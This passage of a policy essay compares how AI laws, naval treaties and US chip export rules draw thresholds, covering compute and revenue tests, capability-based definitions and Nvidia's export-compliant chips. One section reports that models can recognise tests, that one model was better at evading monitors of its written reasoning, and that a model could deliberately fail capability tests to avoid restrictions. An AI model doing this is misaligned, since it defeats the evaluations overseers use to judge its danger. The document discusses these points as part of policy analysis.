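The law is less clear about companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more. The act counts the original run and later fine-tuning together, so the result, at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, seems to be a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and the second company used only a fifth of that. On the most natural reading, neither company has any duties under the act, much as with the European one-third rule. The act could also be read to cover the second company, because the definition of a developer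 refers back to a count that includes the original run.

New York has since adopted California's definitions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether they are covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives a definite answer only for companies that merely use, host or build applications on other developers' models, which it says are not frontier developers.

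### How the tests combine

California's heavier duties apply only to a company that exceeds both thresholds, so a company can avoid them by staying under either one. Article 8(b) of the London treaty also set several conditions, but a sloop had to meet all of them to be exempt.

Under SB 53, a company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with 10^27 FLOP has only the basic duties. Adding conditions to California's upper tier takes companies out of it, whereas adding them to clause (b) would have brought more ships under the treaty limits.

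A developer has to give up less than a navy did to stay exempt. A navy that wanted an exempt sloop had to accept a slow ship with few large guns and no torpedoes, which kept the ship fairly weak. A developer only has to limit its training compute. In theory it could limit its revenue instead, but hardly any company would turn away customers to avoid publishing a risk framework.

In the act's findings, the legislature explains the second test as a way of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is a reasonable proxy for a company's ability to pay for lawyers and safety staff, but a poor one for danger, because a young company can train a very large model with its investors' money before it has much revenue. The legislature also acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law.

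### What New York removed in 2026

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different definition. Governor Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined two kinds of frontier model. The first took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a smaller model that a developer produced from one of the first kind by knowledge distillation, at a compute cost above $5 million, and that had similar capabilities. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this definition with California's wording.

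The cost floor mattered because it would have let the threshold change with the price of computing, without further legislation. The chip in the European Commission's example needs about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $112 million, just over the $100 million floor. If the price fell to $1, the same training would cost $56 million and the model would no longer meet the definition. A developer could then use up to about 1.8 × 10^26 operations before its model was covered. Under the amended act, the threshold stays at 10^26 operations however cheap computing becomes.

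Removing distillation narrowed the law. At the same price, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model from the European examples takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and would cost roughly $7 million. If its developer had distilled it from a frontier model, the original act would have treated it as a frontier model. The amended act would not, because the model uses only 6 per cent of the necessary compute.

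How much this leaves out depends on who does the distilling. The original act imposed its duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that spent $7 million copying a rival's model would have had no duties under either version. The clause would mainly have covered the small, cheap models that large developers distil from their own big ones, and such a developer could have argued that its small model wasn't really similar in capability. Even so, the small versions are often what most people use, and New York no longer requires developers to publish a safety plan for them.

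The amendment removed a third, less noticed group of models. The definition originally covered any AI model above the two figures, but now covers only foundation models. A system trained on narrow data for biology or weapons design is therefore outside the act at any size.

New York also dropped its ban on releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the original act defined as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Cooley lists two other provisions as removed, a yearly outside audit and a $5 million spending minimum in the definition of a large developer. Neither is in the final print of the original bill, where the $5 million figure appears in the distillation clause, so they probably come from an earlier draft.

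### Illinois and the outside audit

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill's engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The three states differ in how they treat the companies they cover.

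| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report a serious incident within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | yes, from 2028 |
| Large developers register with the state | no | yes | yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | $3 million for a repeat |

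In all three states the limit for an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury is 24 hours.

Under the engrossed Illinois text, a large developer and its auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. This is more outside checking than the naval powers accepted in the 1930s, but the auditor judges whether the company has met the law's requirements for large developers. A company that says it trained its biggest model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier developer on that figure, so no auditor checks whether the true figure was higher.

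New York's law exempts universities engaged in academic research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The location requirement barely restricts the law's reach over products offered on the internet. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes every major developer.

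### The definitions in the federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 for comment before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The draft took its threshold of 10^26 operations from state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that it also added a revenue test, under which a company with revenue of $50 million or less would not be a frontier developer. A research company with no product could have trained the largest model in the world without any duties under the act. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, so California's rules could not have applied instead.

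The two sponsors' next bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 (H.R. 9925), dropped the revenue floor for basic duties. Obernolte argued that it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The bill's July text repeats the states' three-part definition of a foundation model almost word for word (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It adds upper tiers based on revenue and spending on AI development together, measured over 36 months (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

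| | Model | Basic duties | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | above 10^26 | any developer of such a model | revenue above $500 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | above 10^26 | revenue above $50 million | broadly as in the states |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | above 10^26 | any developer of such a model | revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; a further tier above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

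The spending test would sort some companies differently. A start-up with revenue of $400 million a year that has spent $3 billion on AI in three years is in the FRONTIER Act's upper tier but not California's. A software company with revenue of $2 billion a year that has spent $500 million on AI in three years is in California's upper tier but not the federal one. Spending on AI seems the better way to identify companies working at the frontier. But the two tests still apply together, so a laboratory with no revenue would remain in the lowest tier however much it spent.

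Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two more proposals appeared in the first days of December 2026. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The choice of threshold has much larger consequences under a licensing law like Schiff's, because a company just over the threshold could lose the right to sell its product, whereas a company just over 10^26 operations in California has to publish a short report.

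### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 line

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's reported threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. A bill with a lower threshold can cover more companies and still require less of them.

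The figure of 10^25 comes from a post by David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to the outlet's summary, the draft would reach start-ups far below 10^25, but Sacks did not write that. His claim is about the future, when start-ups will train larger models as computing gets cheaper.

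Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that compliance costs would weigh most on small firms because richer laboratories can absorb them easily. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

### Would a fixed line catch ordinary developers?

The rough calculation in the table helps to test this. It uses the same chip and the same $2 an hour as before, with the price of computing falling by a quarter each year. Both prices are assumptions, and they cover only the training itself, not staff, data or failed experiments.

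| Training compute | Cost now | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $11 million | $3.6 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $112 million | $36 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.1 billion | $355 million |

Sacks's warning seems right for a threshold of 10^25 operations with no other test. Many start-ups can already raise $11 million, and a small firm could afford $3.6 million. The warning is a much weaker objection to the state laws, because even at the lower price, few ordinary businesses would spend $36 million on one training run, and those that did would have only the basic duties until their revenue passed $500 million. A similar revenue test in Anthropic's draft would answer most of the objection.

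The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues more broadly against fixed thresholds of any size. It sees no strong technical basis for 10^26 and cites Epoch AI's counts to show how quickly the number of models above it will grow. The first was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the number would nearly double every year. The think tank expects that a rule meant for a handful of exceptional systems will become a general burden on AI development.

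The counts cover models, but most of the duties fall on companies. One developer may release several models a year under a single risk framework, so 200 models could come from a few dozen companies or fewer. Each additional model requires a report, which the developer can include in the documentation it already publishes. The projection is better evidence that the 10^26 threshold will stop separating frontier models from others than that it will burden small firms.

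The Center for Data Innovation also objects that the threshold will miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2028, an eighth of the threshold. Distillation and longer reasoning at the time of answering also reduce the training compute needed. This seems the more serious problem. As in Europe, it also conflicts with the complaint about the growing number of models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The think tank proposes that a federal centre define frontier models by their capabilities.

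Supporters of the compute threshold make the more modest claim, in a statement included in a California Legislature analysis, that SB 53 applies only to companies "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on the most advanced models. That was fair in 2025, when almost nobody had crossed 10^26 operations, but it will become less accurate as the price of computing falls. The threshold also costs little to apply. A developer can calculate its training compute before it buys any chips, and a small company can usually tell immediately that it is far below the threshold. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs money even when the result is that the law doesn't apply.

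From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. The department must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and companies can apply it before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. They can usually only estimate compute, whereas publicly traded companies publish audited revenue.

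The department can only recommend changes to the act's scope. According to the legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the scope directly, but under the final act the legislature has to pass any change. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California has to make.

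## Defining regulated models by what they can do

A law could regulate models according to tests of what they can do, rather than the compute used to train them. The naval powers considered a similar change in 1929, when they tried to compare cruisers by fighting value instead of tons.

### The naval yardstick of 1929

The Geneva conference of 1927 had failed because the Americans wanted large cruisers with 8-inch guns and the British wanted a greater number of smaller ones with 6-inch guns. In April 1929 the American diplomat Hugh Gibson proposed to the League of Nations' disarmament commission that the navies agree on a formula, which became known as the yardstick, for measuring a cruiser's fighting value. Each navy could then build the cruisers it preferred, up to the same total value.

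Secretary of State Henry Stimson listed displacement, guns and age as the factors for comparing warships in the State Department's *500.A15a3/50* (1929), a telegram of 11 July to Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London. He left out armour and speed, which he thought depended on the other three, and he did not expect "a mathematical nicety". Later that month, in the State Department's *500.A15a3/79*, he proposed taking a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard. The navies would have to agree only on how much to deduct for age and smaller guns.

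Rear Admiral Hilary Jones had already given President Hoover a formula of this kind in June:

fighting value = displacement × age factor × gun factor

The age factor was 1 for a new ship and fell by 0.02 a year, to 0.6 at twenty years. For the gun factor, Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991). He reasoned that crews could load the smaller gun by hand and fire it faster, and that it was just as effective at normal battle ranges. A twelve-year-old cruiser of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns was therefore worth 7,500 × 0.76 × 0.96, or 5,472 tons of the standard ship.

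The navy's General Board produced a different formula. It left out guns, and its age factor for a ship *n* years old was

1 − (*n* − 2)(*n* + 7) ÷ K

where K is a constant that sets the rate of decline. The Board thought a cruiser kept half its value at twenty years, which makes K 972. On this version the same twelve-year-old ship was worth about 6,030 tons, 10 per cent more than on Jones's.

### Why the governments could not agree on the weights

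The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, wrote in a letter forwarded by Dawes in *500.A15a3/70*, "We now only need the yardstick to make our agreement complete". Dawes reported in *500.A15a3/37* that the Foreign Office had suggested in May that two naval mathematicians, preferably without rank, meet to compare their figures. Instead, Braisted writes, the Americans applied their formulas to each proposal and kept the values secret from the British.

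They had good reason to be careful, because a small change in the gun factor could change which navy counted as stronger. The table applies several gun factors to the cruiser tonnages in the 1930 treaty, without adjusting for the ships' age.

| Value of a ton with 6-inch guns | British Commonwealth | United States | Stronger navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (tons alone) | 339,000 | 323,500 | British, by 15,500 |
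| 0.96 (Jones) | 331,300 | 317,800 | British, by 13,500 |
| 0.68 | 277,500 | 277,600 | about equal |
| 0.50 | 242,900 | 251,800 | American, by 8,900 |

Each government therefore had a reason to assign a high value to the kind of cruiser the other wanted. Jones's figure of 0.96 suited the Americans, although his argument about rates of fire was serious.

The Americans did not act as if they believed that figure. By September the two sides differed mainly over whether three 10,000-ton American cruisers would have 8-inch or 6-inch guns, according to the State Department's *500.A15a3/176*. With a gun factor of 0.96, the smaller guns would have reduced the fighting value of the American cruisers by 1,200 tons, less than half a per cent of the total. The General Board still rejected the 6-inch guns, and the disagreement lasted until the London conference.

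A ship's value also depended on what its owner used it for. In August the Australian Press Association's *REDUCTION OF SEA POWER* reported from New York that cruisers used mainly to police the seas might get a "low valuation". But a navy could move such a ship to the battle fleet as soon as war broke out.

The General Board considered the age and gun factors subjective and thought tonnage the most dependable measure. On 11 September Hoover summoned its members to the White House and had them apply a yardstick formula to the latest British proposal. He took the result as their definition of equality, but they believed they had only done the arithmetic. Braisted writes that Stimson later remembered Jones dismissing the yardstick as camouflage. In June, Gibson had told a British official that each side could state the smallest fleet it would accept and the yardstick could be made to fit.

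The treaty of 1930 contained no such formula. It gave each navy separate tonnages for cruisers with guns above and below 6.1 inches, so nobody had to say how many of one kind equalled one of the other. The only exchange rate left was in Article 18, which let the United States replace each of its last three large-gun cruisers with 15,166 tons of smaller-gun ones. At that rate, a ton with 6-inch guns was worth 0.66 of a ton with 8-inch guns, far below Jones's 0.96. The delegates probably reached this rate by working backwards from equal tonnage, without measuring fighting value. If the United States made all three exchanges, its cruisers would total 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's.

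### High-impact capabilities in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also compares models' abilities. Its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and crossing the 10^25 line only creates a presumption that it does. The Act does not say how many models count as the most advanced, or how close a model must come to match them. On a strict reading, a model slightly behind the leaders in everything would fall outside the definition.

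Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a law firm's guide, describes a second route, in which the European Commission can designate a model using criteria in an annex to the Act. Some of these criteria are also proxies, such as the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the number of registered users. The annex also lists benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and other evaluations of capability, but it gives no weights for the criteria. Two officials could therefore apply the annex to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, whereas Jones's formula at least produced one answer for each ship.

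An internal document seen by Bertuzzi and reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) listed making the criteria more precise among the matters the Commission had de-prioritised for the year. A review of the compute threshold remained a priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission can still designate a model under the annex as it stands, but a developer whose model is below 10^25 FLOP has little guidance on whether its test results could lead to designation.

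The definition also doesn't match the harms the Act is supposed to prevent. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists dangers such as cyberattacks, nuclear or biological disasters, and AI that escapes human control. A model can be dangerous in one of these areas but far behind the leading models in everything else, and the definition fits such a model badly. The biology model ESM3 might be an example.

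### Models within a year of the best

The definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, at least specifies how close a model must be to the most capable ones. It counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

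*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information check AI companies' safety claims. It uses a similar rule to decide what these audits would cover: models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Including systems, meaning models together with the software around them, matters because the same model can do much more with good tools than without them.

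Suppose the best model widely deployed a year ago scores 60 on some set of tests, and today's best scores 80. A model that scores 70 is a frontier model today because it scores above 60. Next year the threshold will be 80, so the model will fall below it, although its abilities have not changed. If it can help someone attack a power grid today, it will still be able to next year. Defences may have improved by then, but the rule does not depend on whether they have.

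The rule also depends on the pace of progress. If next year's best model scored only 82, the line would still be 80, and only models scoring from 80 to 82 would qualify. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and several others. They note that proxies such as compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Before training, a developer can't know how its model will score or what its rivals will have released by the time it is finished.

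Their definition also leaves out narrow models with dangerous abilities. They suggest setting several thresholds, any one of which would be enough for a model to be regulated, with one for general ability and others for particular risks. They also suggest letting regulators with technical expertise grant quick exemptions. Both remedies would reduce mistakes, but the second gives officials a good deal of discretion, and companies might find it hard to predict how they would use it.

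Because it objects to fixed compute thresholds, the Center for Data Innovation wants regulated models to be defined by the capabilities relevant to the risks, with the definition updated regularly. It treats the EU's comparison with the most advanced models as an existing example. But the two rules would cover different models. A rule based on danger should keep covering a model that can help make a weapon, however old it is, while the EU rule stops covering it once enough better models exist.

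### Thresholds in companies' own frameworks

AI companies have set their own thresholds based on models' capabilities. A typical safety framework names a dangerous ability and lists the safeguards the company will apply once a model has it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets each company choose those thresholds.

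Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known types of weapon, and the higher one concerns help with novel types. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

Capability thresholds describe the harm directly, unlike training compute or a place in the rankings, but they are much harder to apply. No responsible tester can ask a model to design a new pathogen and then build it to see whether it works, so the company has to use safer tasks that seem to need the same skills. The test is therefore also a proxy, though probably a closer one than compute.

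The company also decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators test for biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, but almost always under confidential contracts negotiated with the developer. An evaluator who depends on the company for access to the next model may hesitate to publish an unwelcome result. Brundage and colleagues also found that company frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high. A developer might therefore keep every promise in its framework and still release a model that most people would consider dangerous.

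### What a low score can prove

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement about the biology threshold but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. A company can prepare for an ability that improves steadily, because it can see its models approaching the threshold. But the last test before a sudden jump gives no warning, and the company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks before the next test.

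Failure at a dangerous task is also weaker evidence of what a model can do than success, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it bad instructions, too few tools or too little time. The result also depends on how much the tester is willing to spend, since longer reasoning can raise a score. A legal threshold would have to specify these conditions, but a determined attacker would not have to follow them.

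A newer difficulty is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI's safety report found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These findings do not prove that it hid any abilities. The problem is more obvious in tests of conduct, where a model might behave well only because it recognises the test. But to avoid restrictions, a model could also deliberately fail a test of ability, so testers would find a low score harder to trust.

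Test results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, or to the software around it, can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A model's training compute never falls and rises only when somebody trains the model further, but its measured capability can change when a customer connects it to better tools. A law based on capability would need repeated tests and a rule for which changes are large enough to require a new test.

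### Should a rule reward a lower score?

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), in The Next Web, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent. The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test but took away only about a sixth of its gain over the previous model.

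Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse, and there is no sign that it was avoiding a legal threshold. But if a law had set the threshold at 85 per cent on that test, the change would have exempted the model from regulation.

A developer might avoid a threshold based on capability by making its model worse at hacking, which in principle is a good outcome because it reduces the danger itself. A developer that stays under a compute threshold may still produce a dangerous model by distillation or longer reasoning. Making models worse at hacking also makes them less useful to companies looking for flaws in their own software, but a government that worries about cyberattacks might reasonably accept that.

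Regulators can observe only a model's test score. A developer that knows the test could lower the score by removing the material that resembles its questions, while leaving the rest of the model's hacking ability almost intact. Secret tests that change often would make this harder, but they would also make it harder for honest developers to find out in advance whether the law covered them.

Further training can also restore removed knowledge. Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware can now train the model on the missing material. A low score is more reassuring for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer controls further training.

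Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. The safeguards are meant to stop most users from reaching knowledge the model still has. The European guidelines accept test results but not safeguards as evidence against systemic risk, so Moonshot's method could help a developer escape the stricter duties, while Anthropic's could not. This difference in treatment is hard to justify for a model with public parameters if retraining can cheaply restore the removed knowledge.

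A better test would measure the ability that a capable user could restore. Brundage and colleagues describe a partial precedent in OpenAI's assessment of its open-weight model gpt-oss, which examined versions fine-tuned to increase certain dangerous capabilities. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the test would measure its hacking score after someone had trained it on the missing material. If a few thousand dollars of computing brought the score back to 90 per cent, a regulator should treat it as a model that scores 90 per cent.

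## AI chips designed to fall under American export limits

In AI, the best-documented examples of products designed to fall under a legal limit are chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it identifies them by their published specifications. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed three products for Chinese customers to fall under the limits then in force: the A800, the H800 and the H20. The rules do not limit the models that buyers train on the chips.

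### The two tests of October 2022

Training a large model takes thousands of chips. Each does part of the arithmetic and exchanges results with the others, so training speed depends on the links between chips as well as the chips themselves. According to Fortune (2023), the government limited link speed because chips with fast links are the ones that suit data centres and supercomputers.

The limits are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.) A chip needed a licence if it met both of these tests:

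1. its connections to other chips, apart from memory, carried 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more in total;
2. its processing score was 4,800 or more.

The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The bureau used the highest figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Officials reviewed most applications to export such chips to China with a presumption of denial.

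Both limits closely matched the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia could avoid the rule by reducing either figure, and it chose to reduce the link speed. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune gives the A800's link speed as 400 GB/s. The other main specifications stayed nearly the same, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. One Chinese server maker offered the A800 in a product it had previously advertised with the A100.

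Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 GB/s, so a software setting that kept the A800 below that rate would not have exempted it.

HotHardware wondered whether Nvidia had left room to sell a 500 GB/s version the next year. The rule would have allowed one, so Nvidia reduced the A800's link speed more than it had to. Including the chip's ordinary 64 GB/s connection to the rest of the computer, as the rule required, the faster version's total would have been 564 GB/s, compared with 464 GB/s for the A800.

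The H800 was a similar version of the H100, the A100's successor, with links of 400 GB/s instead of 900. Fudzilla reported 300, but it seems to have halved the legal limit instead of the H100's speed. The H800 kept a processing score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit for processing, but needed no licence because its link speed was below the limit for links.

Slowing the links between chips reduces performance by a smaller percentage than it reduces link speed. If a group of chips spends 20 per cent of its time exchanging data, cutting link speed by a third makes the exchanges take 50 per cent longer and the whole job 10 per cent longer. With the H800's larger cut, the job takes 25 per cent longer. Good software can reduce the delay by letting the chips calculate while data is moving.

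### The revision of October 2023

A year later the bureau rewrote the definition after seeing what manufacturers had built, as the naval powers did in 1930 and 1936. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The new version dropped the link-speed test, as JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* notes, and used two other measures:

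total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

performance density = total processing performance ÷ area of the processing silicon in square millimetres

The factor of 2 counts both the multiplication and the addition in each step. For most chips, the first measure equals the old score. The table shows how the two measures worked together for data-centre chips going to China.

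| Total processing performance | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | the same |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | to notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days for an objection |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | the same |
| any other combination | | nothing under this rule |

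The density test was meant to stop customers from combining smaller chips to match a forbidden one. If Nvidia had cut the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have scored 1,664 but still been restricted, because its density would have been above 5.92. Four equal chips would have scored 1,248 each and escaped the limits, but the buyer would have had to connect four times as many.

Chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 were exempt if the company neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, as with chips for video games.

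### The A800 under both versions

The A800 has the same silicon as the A100, with an area of 826 square millimetres.

| | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing (limit 4,800) | 312 × 16 = 4,992, over | 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, over |
| Links (limit 600 GB/s) | 464 GB/s, under | no test |
| Density (limit 5.92) | no test | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04, over |
| Result | no licence needed | licence needed, presumption of denial |

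Slowing the chip by 4 per cent would have brought it under both licensing limits, but Nvidia would still have had to notify the bureau. To avoid the notification requirement with the same silicon, Nvidia would have had to cut the score to below 2,400, less than half the original. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* predicted that the revision would end sales of both chips.

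### The H20

Nvidia accepted that loss of speed in its next chip for China, the H20. The chip scored 2,368, just under 2,400, although its die was as large as the H100's. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 the full link speed it had cut from the H800. It also gave the chip faster memory than the H100's. The figures below are the commonly reported ones.

| | H100 | H20 |
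|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Total processing performance | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Link speed | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, and it matters most when a model is answering queries. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each one. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, this takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21. The arithmetic takes either chip less than half a millisecond, so the H20 answers a single user about a fifth faster.

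In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once, so it does far more arithmetic for each read from memory, and processing speed becomes the limit. If both chips run at half their peak speed, training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 million chip-hours on the H100 and 24 million on the H20.

The H20's advantage in answering queries shrinks on a busy server, because the server can read the parameters once for many users. By the same rough arithmetic, the H100 outperforms the H20 above about 44 simultaneous queries. The true number is probably higher, because the chip also has to read stored data for each conversation. The H20's advantage matters more for models that reason at length, since they write many more tokens. Some later stages of training also consist largely of generating practice answers, so the H20 was useful for part of the training process too.

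### Licences and sales, 2025 to 2026

The H20 was below every published limit, so in April 2025 the government restricted it by name. *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips* reports that the licence requirement covered the H20, AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. Nvidia's filing that month described equivalent chips as those that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. This partly restored the link-speed test that the bureau had dropped in 2023. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use.

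The government lifted the ban after three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, but sales hardly recovered. A summary of *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call* puts H20 revenue at about $50 million for the quarter ending in October 2025, compared with $4.3 billion from gaming.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of much stronger chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee (JD Supra). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

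Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a score of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for the MI325X. The MI325X's score is within 1 per cent of the limit, but this time the government seems to have set the limit to fit an existing chip.

Other conditions make it hard to design a new chip around these figures. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. A model made for China, like the H20, could hardly qualify because it would have almost no American sales. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment before export, whereas in 2022 the bureau relied on the manufacturer's brochure.

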